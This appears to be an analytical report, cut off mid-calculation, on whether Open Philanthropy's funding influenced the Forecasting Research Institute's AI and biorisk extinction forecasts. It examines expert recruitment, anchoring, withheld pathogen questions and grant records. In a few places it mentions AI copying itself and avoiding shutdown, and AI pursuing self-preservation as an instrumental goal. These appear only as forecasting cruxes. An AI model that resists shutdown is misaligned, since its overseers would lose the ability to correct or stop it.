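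That September, two months after the results came out, Open Philanthropy gave FRI a $75,000 prize. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview." The prize was separate from the AI Worldviews Contest but larger than any of the contest's awards, which went to six of the 135 entries. One winning essay argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another was titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default."

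The prizes went to strong challenges that hadn't necessarily changed the judges' minds. Commenting on the results, Schukraft wrote that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton" and that they were unsurprisingly more skeptical than the staff. This is a little awkward because the rules gave two-thirds of the judging weight to how far an entry changed a judge's beliefs. On an online forum, some readers who considered the danger urgent were upset by the choice of winners, and one asked Open Philanthropy to explain how the entries had influenced its thinking.

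The tournament had a clearer effect on work about biology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science if faster progress might also help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. The paper lists Matt Clancy as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy and includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily his employer's. He calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, meaning the best anyone could feasibly produce. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use different forecasts.

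The results of Clancy's model depend heavily on whether it uses the domain experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts. He calculated that the experts' answers implied an annual risk of death from the new biological dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' answers did, and an annual extinction risk 140 times as high. If extinction risk is left out, the benefits of science outweigh the harm under either group's numbers. With the experts' extinction risk included, one version of the model implies that it is better not to accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold under the superforecasters' numbers.

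Clancy, who works for a funder that worries about catastrophe, says he leans toward the superforecasters, the less worried group. He used their estimates in an argument about what a philanthropist should fund. But the paper covers biological dangers and deliberately sets aside those from AI, so it doesn't show that the low AI estimates influenced anyone.

### Open disagreement or evidence without effect?

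The kinder interpretation is that Open Philanthropy's staff paid attention to good arguments against their position, publicized them, and still thought the risk was higher. The evidence supports most of this. Carlsmith gave specific reasons for disagreeing and admitted that the results counted against his view. His doubts about deferring to superforecasters on AI have also held up fairly well, since they turned out to forecast AI progress poorly. But those forecasting errors bear mainly on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and the panel that reviewed his report was already more confident than he was that it would be feasible by 2070. The two sides disagreed about whether people could recover from a serious failure, and no benchmark result has settled that.

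A critic could reply that a funder can easily pay for dissent and then ignore it. When the contest opened, David Thorstad, a philosopher who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, made the related complaint that Open Philanthropy held strong and niche views about AI and should include outside judges. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, and he expected most entries to come from people who already thought much as the staff did. But he answered that an outside judge would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. That is reasonable for a contest meant to inform a funder, but it also means that the staff decided which objections to their own views had merit.

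For AI, the second interpretation is hard to rule out. Carlsmith moved "somewhat" and the judges didn't move "a ton," but neither gave before-and-after figures. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 came out between the tournament and the prize and gave many people a reason to worry more. An employee could have become less worried because of the superforecasters and more worried because of GPT-4, and ended up with the same estimate.

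The range of estimates among Open Philanthropy's own staff may be the best clue to why the low estimates caused so little trouble. Staff estimates already differed by a factor of ten, from 5% to 50%, and the organization still spent heavily on AI safety. An outside estimate of 1% for a narrower question may therefore not have threatened its grants, and rewarding FRI may have taken little courage.

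## What influence funders had on the study, and what publication shows

The only change funders are known to have made to the tournament's content concerned biology. The main tournament did not ask how likely pathogens are to cause a catastrophe or extinction. In a footnote to the post on the AI results, Hadshar attributes this to "concerns among our funders about information hazards." An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm, such as a workable idea for making a virus deadlier. FRI reports no similar restriction on the questions about AI.

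The idea for the study came from the researchers, so no funder had to commission a study of extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, after Ord's book had come out and after the pandemic had led various people to claim they had predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of long-term risks and couldn't find one. Researchers do tend to propose what they expect someone to fund, however, and the tournament's main subjects (AI, biology, nuclear war and climate change) are close to Ord's.

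### The missing questions about pathogens

Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that a long written argument about how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could have given someone ideas for causing such a pandemic. The organizers therefore moved these questions to short surveys before and after the tournament, in which participants gave numbers without reasons.

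The restriction was narrow. Fourteen other questions about biology remained, covering laboratory leaks, assassinations with biological weapons, attacks by states and by other groups, and the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Teams could therefore discuss in writing how a virus might kill 80 million people, but not 800 million. They also discussed pathogens when forecasting AI risk, because many participants thought an AI might use one, and FRI published extracts from those discussions. The restriction probably kept little dangerous information out of circulation.

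The drawback was that the two groups never got to argue about extinction from engineered pathogens. In the final survey, the median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts, a hundredfold gap, compared with an eightfold gap for AI. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters had cut their estimate about tenfold while the experts had raised theirs slightly. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so the 1% figure is not very reliable. Arguing might not have narrowed the gap, since it changed opinions about AI very little.

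FRI doesn't say which funders objected. The question was already in the survey at the start of the tournament, so the organizers must have made the decision by June 2022, six months before Open Philanthropy's first grants to FRI. This timing suggests that the objection came from the Long-Term Future Fund or the Musk Foundation, though Open Philanthropy had paid for planning in 2021 and could have offered an opinion. The organizers may not have needed much persuading, since Karger and colleagues had included a section on managing information hazards in their 2022 design paper.

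FRI also disclosed the funders' involvement unevenly. In the biology post, Williams attributes the decision to "concerns about information hazards" and doesn't mention funders. The fuller explanation is in a footnote to the post about AI.

This episode shows that the organizers would change the study's content for a funder, which makes other requests easier to imagine. However, the change removed arguments, not numbers. FRI still published the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01%, one of the lowest in the study. A funder hoping to spread alarm about pandemics would have gained more from four months of written scenarios.

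### Who the experts were

FRI wrote in its report that the sample "drew heavily" from the effective altruism movement. About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 of 80) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly eight of 89). *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post from 2026, adds that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. The critic concludes that FRI selected people who were already worried.

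These percentages are unsurprising given the recruitment call. *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament* appeared on the movement's online forum with an endorsement from MacAskill, who called taking part "a very high-impact activity." It invited anyone who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally," and offered $2,000 to $10,000 for 12 to 16 weeks of part-time work. The organizers asked applicants about their views on existential risk before choosing among them, so they could have favored people who were worried about it.

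There is no evidence that the funders influenced who took part. According to a passage that a reader quoted under FRI's announcement, two analysts independently categorized the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The critic omits that FRI also wrote to academic departments and research laboratories. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc. and had earned the title either in a 2015 study or by doing well in the company's later tournaments, so a funder would find it hard to fill that group with people who worry about AI.

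So if recruitment biased the results, it probably did so through the experts. A critic could argue that it brought the funders' outlook into the study by inflating the experts' median of 3%, even though it didn't affect the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts, or about 41%, came from the movement, and that all 12 gave estimates above 3%. Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers instead of the 15th. Depending on how the answers were spread, that could be far below 3%, so recruitment could explain a good part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

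FRI has conceded some of this. When a reader asked about the biorisk experts, FRI replied that several of its recruitment channels were "EA-adjacent" and that these experts were probably more worried than attendees at an ordinary global health security conference. It then edited the post to say that the group was unlikely to be representative, rather than that it "may not be". It declined to name the experts' employers, citing confidentiality.

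Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the experts depended on grants from Open Philanthropy or similar funders, which would be the most useful number. Meetup attendance is a poor substitute, because the 42% figure includes anyone who went once out of curiosity and might leave out someone whose whole laboratory depends on an Open Philanthropy grant.

The specialists did not simply repeat the movement's best-known estimates, though. The table compares their medians with the odds in Ord's book.

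| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Specialists in that risk, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord thought engineered pathogens were about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the specialists' figures for the two risks differed by a factor of about two. The nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war was more than five times Ord's, even though Ord was estimating a broader outcome. People who had taken their numbers from the movement should have come closer to its ranking.

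### Does concern come before the career?

Defenders of the field can attribute the 42% to self-selection. Someone who concludes that AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to study the problem, go to meetups about it and look for a job in it, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will study something else. A group of AI risk experts would then be unusually worried even if no foundation had ever funded the field.

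In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, which fits this account. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preventing their own shutdown. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 (strong disagreement), academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

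The pattern also fits the rival explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worried, worried people may seek out the arguments, or both the knowledge and the worry may come from belonging to a social circle that grants help to sustain. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The sample is also small, since about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

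Some high estimates come from well outside the movement. Field cites a much larger survey of authors at a leading machine learning conference, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Worried people may have been more likely to answer that survey too. Inviting more people doesn't solve this problem, as a 2025 study of how language models might affect biological risk showed. FRI approached 1,500 biosecurity experts, warned them that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours, and got 46 complete responses.

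The reply is probably right about where most of the worry comes from. But it doesn't rule out funder influence, because money affects how many worried people stay in the field. Suppose that 100 people enter a field because they fear AI and 100 because they find it interesting, and that a foundation then pays for jobs that appeal mainly to the fearful. Ten years later, an honest pollster will find that most of the field's experts are afraid, even though nobody has changed anyone's mind or interfered with the poll. If Open Philanthropy raised the tournament's expert median, it most likely did so in this way, years before Tetlock's team applied for a grant.

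### The earlier estimates that participants saw

People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A reader of Hadshar's post found seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk that the organizers gave participants. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader suspected that the experts' median ended up near these estimates because the experts were unconsciously afraid to stray too far from them.

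The final medians only partly fit this explanation. The AI experts' 3% is lower than most figures on the list, and the superforecasters had the same material but ended at 0.38%. The reader thought superforecasters might resist anchors better, or might have noticed that most of the estimates came from effective altruists. If so, the list explains much less than it first seemed to, because its effect depends on what people already thought of its sources.

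A participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% made the opposite complaint. The material mentioned Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate, and this person suspected that many participants took these as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look even crazier by going higher. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of the group had used Carlsmith's chain of premises with their own probabilities, and suspected that such chains tend to produce estimates near 5% no matter who fills them in, because people can't fully imagine each step and so give probabilities closer to the middle of the scale.

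Both complaints could be right, since an anchor pulls low estimates up and high ones down. Suppose five forecasters would have said 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 20% and 40% without seeing earlier estimates, and the list moves each of them halfway to 5%. Their answers become 2.55%, 2.75%, 3.5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The two highest estimates fall sharply, but the median rises from 2% to 3.5% because it started below the anchor.

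The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was also well below 5%, so if the list changed it at all, it almost certainly raised it. The direction of any effect on the AI experts is unknown. The organizers could have measured the list's effect by showing it to only a random half of the participants.

The shaping claim predicts this kind of design choice, but nothing suggests that a funder asked for it. The organizers were passing on published estimates, and most of the people who had published one were worried about AI. Carlsmith had worked out his estimate at Open Philanthropy. The funder influenced the study here by having paid for part of the literature that participants read.

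The tournament's design also made it harder for participants who were worried about AI to persuade the others. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more concerned about AI than most, complained that the organizers spread the debate over 59 questions, assigning him at least 15 and encouraging him to take on more. He wanted to concentrate on a few points that drive the disagreement, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Organizers who wanted to raise the estimates of AI risk would have given people like McCluskey more time on AI.

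### Review and framing

Hadshar thanks several FRI staff members and "our external reviewers," whom she doesn't name. Williams thanks only FRI staff. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone from Open Philanthropy read a draft about AI before FRI released it. That wouldn't be unusual, since people in this small field often comment on each other's drafts, and no public account describes a funder asking for changes. But FRI could have removed the doubt by naming the reviewers.

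The order in which FRI presented its results is easier to judge, since a funder that wanted to raise alarm would have wanted the experts' higher estimates first. In its announcement, FRI does begin the first takeaway with the experts' estimates of catastrophe and extinction from all causes, but it gives the superforecasters' lower estimates in the next sentence. FRI later reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk.

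Hadshar's summary lists the AI results in the reverse order. It opens with the superforecasters' tiny estimates for 2030 and doesn't reach the experts' 3% until the fifth point. The fourth point is that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if AGI arrives by 2070. This is the only point that tilts toward alarm, because the summary doesn't warn that the change in the question's wording might account for the whole increase.

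FRI's staff also had to reduce a large amount of text to a short list of arguments, which gave them plenty of room to favor one side. Karger himself raised this problem with Rodriguez and Harris, warning that the summary was "filtered through our understanding of what was happening." Hadshar's footnotes help readers check for this, because they quote the teams directly and give each team's number. One team had listed the idea that an AI might cool the planet to benefit its computers as an argument for lower risk. Hadshar moved it to the arguments for higher risk and said so, and the quotation supports the change.

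A funder could most easily influence how a study's results are interpreted, since softening a paragraph requires no change to the data. Yet when Karger and colleagues explain in the abstract of their 2025 journal article why neither side persuaded the other, they single out the extreme forecasts of "strong AI-risk proponents" and don't similarly criticize the skeptics. When the article appeared, Open Philanthropy, whose staff included several strong proponents of AI risk, had been funding FRI for more than two years. A funder with control over the text would have been very unlikely to choose that example.

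### What publication proves

Since FRI did publish, how far should this lower anyone's suspicion? Bayes' rule gives the answer once we put numbers on the possibilities. Let S be the claim that the funder suppresses low estimates, and R the release of a low estimate. Then

P(S given R) = P(R given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(R given S) × P(S) + P(R given not S) × P(not S)]

P(S) is how likely the claim seemed before the release, and P(R given S) is how likely the release would be if the claim were true. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% suspicion. Suppose also that a suppressing funder would let the result out 20% of the time, and that without suppression it would come out 95% of the time (some studies never get finished). The reader's suspicion should fall to

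0.20 × 0.30 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 8%

That is a large drop. But now suppose the claim is that the funder chooses grantees who already share its views. Such a funder has no reason to block a study once it has paid for it, and the only obstacle is that like-minded grantees would be less likely to run a study that produces a low number. If we put the chance of release at 80%, the suspicion barely moves:

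0.80 × 0.30 ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 27%

All these inputs are invented, but some affect the result more than others. If only 70% of honest studies are published, the 8% becomes 11%. If a suppressing funder would release the result 60% of the time, instead of the assumed 20%, the 8% becomes 21%. The argument therefore depends mainly on how easily a funder could have stopped this study, and several facts suggest that it would have been difficult.

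Tetlock's reputation makes the tournament's numbers credible, but it is also one reason their publication is weaker evidence about the funder. A funder that tried to bury his results would have risked a public quarrel with someone journalists would believe. A less eminent researcher would have been far easier to silence, so Tetlock's case reveals little about how a funder would treat one.

A funder couldn't have kept the result secret. The participants knew their own forecasts and read those of other teams in the last stage, so dozens of people left with a fair idea of how low the superforecasters' estimates were. Several have since discussed their experience in public. The recruitment call had also announced the tournament to the whole movement in the spring of 2022, and people would have asked what became of it. A funder could still have hoped that rumors would attract less attention than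 a report with Tetlock's name on it.

Open Philanthropy was not a named sponsor of the tournament, so it could have applied pressure only through its other grants to FRI. If we assume that a funder in that position that wanted to suppress the results would have failed or not tried 90% of the time, publication lowers the suspicion only from 30% to 29%.

The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report is better evidence on this point because Open Philanthropy was the paying client. If a funder inclined to suppress results would have released that review only 20% of the time, the original calculation is better justified here. Applying the original numbers to both releases would reduce a 30% suspicion to about 2% if they were independent, but they weren't. Both involved prominent superforecasters, and Good Judgment released the review three months after FRI had published a similar result.

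The calculation also assumes that the reader picked the tournament without knowing its result, but people cite it because it produced a low estimate and FRI published it. If a funder paid for ten studies with low results and had an 80% chance of suppressing each one, the chance of at least one being published would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Anyone searching for a counterexample would probably find one, and finding it should lower a 30% suspicion of suppression only to about 28%.

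A better test would start from the grants, which were made before anyone knew the results. Open Philanthropy lists its grants publicly, so a critic could find every AI risk study it funded, check which findings were reported, and ask the researchers what happened to the rest.

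## Whether Open Philanthropy kept funding the institute

Open Philanthropy gave FRI more money after the low estimates came out than before. It has awarded the institute about $11.4 million since July 2023, nearly all of it in two general support grants from February 2025. This is strong evidence that the funder did not punish FRI for its results. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers hold back for fear of losing money, because Open Philanthropy provided roughly 80% to 90% of FRI's contributions through 2024.

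### The grants

The table leaves out the $6.3 million that Open Philanthropy committed to FRI in December 2022, because only decisions made after July 2023 can properly test whether the funder punished the institute.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Were the low estimates public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By spring 2023 | $150,000 | Project on disagreement about AI risk | No |
| September 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the tournament report | Yes |
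| Probably 2024 | $60,000 | Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | Probably |
| Probably 2024 | $100,000 | Benchmark of AI models' forecasting ability | Probably |
| Probably 2024 | $1,071,000 | Panel of AI experts, over two years | Probably |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support, over three years | Yes |

The dates marked "probably" come from matching the awards to amounts in FRI's tax filings. Siviq, a website of nonprofit tax data, lists $225,000 in contributions to FRI for 2023, which is the sum of the $150,000 grant and the $75,000 prize. The three smaller awards in the middle of the table must therefore belong to another year, and 2024 fits best. FRI ended 2024 with $535,500 in uncollected pledges, exactly half of the money for the expert panel.

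The $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave FRI for the project is a poor test of whether it would punish FRI for the tournament's results, because FRI ran the project in April and May 2023, before those results were public. Open Philanthropy wanted the project to identify the main views and arguments behind the disagreement about AI risk.

When Schukraft announced the prize that September, he said that Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament specifically. He also disclosed the $6.3 million for FRI's later research, which FRI had left out of its footnote. Open Philanthropy classed the prize under its work on global catastrophic risks in general.

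Most of the money, including the $60,000, came from the forecasting program, according to Good Ventures. But the program on risks from advanced AI, whose assumptions the tournament had challenged, made Open Philanthropy's grants for the disagreement project, a benchmark with Steinhardt's laboratory, and the expert panel. The people running that program had the most reason to punish FRI, if anyone at the funder did, and they appear to have given it about $1.2 million after the results came out.

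Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes the panel's purpose as forecasting "potentially harmful AI capabilities" and technical milestones. Open Philanthropy's later description covers capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. The AI program therefore accepted something much broader than the list of dangers that a critic could take the earlier wording to mean it was paying for.

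The 2025 grants are the best test because they are large and came 19 months after the report. They average $3.36 million a year, 60% more than the $2.1 million a year that Open Philanthropy promised in December 2022. Open Philanthropy says the grants support research on estimating existential risks and finding early warning signs of them. So the funder didn't steer FRI toward subjects less likely to produce another embarrassingly low estimate. The 60% increase would mean less if similar grantees had received much larger increases, which is worth checking.

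In 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed its forecasting program. The Forecasting Fund became inactive on March 30, though Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including one for AI. The closure was probably not a reaction to FRI's estimates, because they were almost three years old and the closure affected the whole field. Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, but it warned applicants that it would now support fewer projects. No new grant to FRI from 2026 is publicly known, but the general support should last until early 2028.

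### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The $150,000 paid for the follow-up in which 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants tried to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute gave them eight weeks to read background material, make forecasts and argue online and on video calls. Some tournament participants had wished for this. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

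The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined more narrowly than Ord does. It counted extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Like the tournament's definitions, this definition leaves out permanent rule by machines over a surviving humanity.

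| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussion caused little of even this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so neither the 20% nor the skeptics' 0.12% shows what experts in general believe. Still, a project that Open Philanthropy paid for reported the 0.12% estimate, which is lower than the tournament's 0.38% even though it covers a slightly broader outcome.

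Each group looked for "cruxes," events that would change its members' minds, usually by 2030. FRI gives an example of a good one. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will drop to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average has to match the starting point:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

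The two groups' best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics were unimpressed by theory but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the groups' median members only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

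Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy turned out to be weak cruxes. The superforecasters had a bad record on AI benchmarks, but a skeptic can be badly wrong about how quickly AI will win a mathematics medal and still have little reason, by their own reasoning, to change their estimate of extinction risk.

The groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. They differed on how soon AI would far exceed people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of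 many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The skeptics thought even their low estimates justified concern. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the right policy response was the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Even if the project had favored the skeptics' lower estimates, its funder could still have found support for its spending in their views.

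Open Philanthropy's staff could comment on this report before its release, and FRI's acknowledgments list Karnofsky and Clancy among those who did. This is ordinary academic practice. Employees of a worried funder therefore saw the unwelcome 0.12% estimate in advance, and FRI still published it in the abstract. This kind of detail is missing for the tournament.

### Questions that might change minds

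Open Philanthropy also funded a study that began in May 2022, before the tournament opened. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters judge how informative each one would be.

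A question is informative in this sense if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. The new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and a failed response to them, provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would. These figures are rough because they rest on difficult judgments by eight raters.

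The experts in this study gave extinction an average probability of 17%, while the AI experts in the tournament gave it a median of 3%. A few very high estimates can pull an average above the median, but recruitment probably explains more of the gap. McCaslin and colleagues describe their experts as highly concerned about AI and concede that they can't separate the effects of expertise from those of prior worry.

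A critic could see a pattern in the conditional-trees study and the project with 22 participants, since both used Open Philanthropy's money and unusually worried experts, and both produced expert figures far above 3%. FRI could fairly answer that studying a disagreement requires recruiting people who disagree, and it was open about whom it had chosen. But FRI needed a broader sample to learn what AI experts in general believe, and the grant for the expert panel paid for one.

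### The panel's lower estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. Many of the early questions were not about disaster. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity, assist with 18% of American work hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The Forecasting Research Institute explained in a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* that it usually studies risk in separate projects, with participants who know the subject closely, but would add some risk questions later.

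It did so in the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. FRI used almost the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table compares the median estimates for catastrophes caused by AI. The last row comes from AI models.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
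| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's 5% estimate for 2100 is less than half that of the tournament's AI experts. The difference may mean that the tournament's experts were more worried than most, as critics of its recruitment suspected. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for the evidence. The difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are made up of different people. Their estimates for 2030 are nearly equal, but the panel had about four and a half years left when it answered, compared with about eight in the tournament, so the panel saw more risk per year in the near future.

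The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does not give the number of experts who answered this wave, and focuses on how the risk depends on the pace of progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and AI's share of all catastrophic risk is about 67% rather than about 30%.

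Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller AI disasters. They put a 70% chance on an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. So the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

FRI's presentation of this wave leaned slightly toward alarm. Its six headline findings include the likely harm event and the fivefold increase, but not the overall 5%. FRI published the panel's overall figures a few months later, when it launched an automated dashboard.

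### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced the dashboard on September 11 in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each week, four leading AI models forecast the chance of various disasters, and FRI reports the median. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

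The models' median forecast was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the panel's figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other two models also came from these companies, so the median reflects less diversity than four separate forecasters would suggest. The models can also access earlier human estimates online, including FRI's, so their agreement with one of those estimates would only weakly confirm it.

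FRI argues that the dashboard should be taken seriously because AI has caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark, but that doesn't give the models a track record on catastrophes. The dashboard makes it easier to see how estimates respond to news and to changes in wording, because models can answer as many times as needed.

In its announcement, FRI points out that human experts gave lower figures. This makes it hard to argue that the funder wanted the dashboard to replace FRI's low human estimates with higher ones, though it would be a convenient way to do so.

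### Why Open Philanthropy might have renewed

The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy values better forecasting methods regardless of the results. It had supported Tetlock since 2016, long before he published a low estimate of AI risk. In its 2026 call for proposals, it sought forecasts that were accurate and useful for important decisions and expressed no preference for high or low ones, though it favored work on global catastrophic risks. The closure of the Forecasting Fund also suggests that, at least by 2026, forecasting had to serve the funder's other goals to keep its support.

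The staff may also have wanted someone to explain the disagreement about AI. That was the stated purpose of the $150,000 grant, and it also fits the conditional-trees study. It explains the $10 million in general support less completely, because FRI also works on other subjects, including nuclear risk.

A more cynical explanation is that a dissenting grantee gives the funder credibility. When critics accuse Open Philanthropy of paying for alarming conclusions, it can point to an institute that published an estimate of 0.38% and got a prize for it. If so, the funder would want FRI's dissent to be visible but would not let it affect AI safety grants. The public praise and the staff's small changes of opinion fit this explanation, but they also fit the more innocent possibility that the staff found the tournament impressive but unconvincing.

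These motives can coexist, and the grant totals don't show which ones applied. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often record probabilistic predictions about how grants will turn out. Any predictions from February 2025 would show whether they hoped their $10 million would buy more accurate forecasts, a list of cruxes, or attention from people outside the movement. Notes from the renewal decision would also help.

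Open Philanthropy's other grants could also help show its motives. A funder that wants credibility would probably prefer dissenters with Tetlock's reputation and have little interest in an unknown researcher who finds that the risk is low, while one that cares about methods would probably support that researcher if the work is good. A funder that mainly wants to understand the disagreement about AI would probably lose interest once further studies stop producing new arguments. Without such comparisons, an interest in methods is most likely the main reason, given the long relationship with Tetlock, but the evidence is circumstantial.

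### How much FRI depends on one funder

Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a profile based on tax filings, lists Good Ventures as FRI's only institutional donor. One Good Ventures payment was $2,676,400. FRI's 2022 contributions were exactly twice that, $5,352,800, which suggests that FRI recorded two equal installments of the same award. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied essentially all of FRI's contributions in its first two years.

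Open Philanthropy's share of FRI's funding is less clear for 2024. FRI received $3,014,850 that year, and the three awards that Open Philanthropy probably made then total $1,231,000, or 41%. Another $952,875 of the December 2022 commitment is missing from the earlier totals. If FRI received that money in 2024, the share rises to 72%.

| Period | Contributions to FRI | Probable share from Open Philanthropy |
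|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5,352,800 | About 100% |
| 2023 | $225,000 | 100% |
| 2024 | $3,014,850 | 41% to 72% |
| All three years | $8,592,650 | 79% to 90% |

At least $830,000 therefore came from donors whom FRI's public filings don't name, probably all of it in 2024. That money made FRI more independent, but the 2025 grants may have reversed this. They come to $3.36 million a year, enough to cover nearly 1.5 times what FRI spent in 2024.

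Under US law, a public charity normally has to get at least a third of its support from a broad range of sources. Only a small part of each large private donor's gifts counts toward that third. FRI's share for 2022 to 2024 works out to about 30%, which is allowed because new charities have five years to build a broader base.

FRI spent only $320 in 2022, $1.4 million in 2023 and $2.3 million in 2024, according to Grantable, so it saved much of its early funding. It ended 2024 with $5 million in net assets, equal to a little over two years of spending at that year's rate. Donors had restricted more than half of this to particular purposes or periods, leaving about one year's worth that FRI could use freely.

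FRI also has fewer places to apply for funding than Tetlock's team did in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the two funders credited in the tournament report, is closing and spending its remaining money. The Forecasting Fund is gone too, so FRI's next large application may go to a Coefficient Giving team that works on AI.

### Researchers who expect to reapply

A renewed grant shows what the funder decided, but researchers have to choose their words before they know the decision. Suppose an institute's director believes that publishing a very low estimate would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 85%. For a grant of $10.08 million, the expected loss is

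0.05 × $10,080,000 = $504,000

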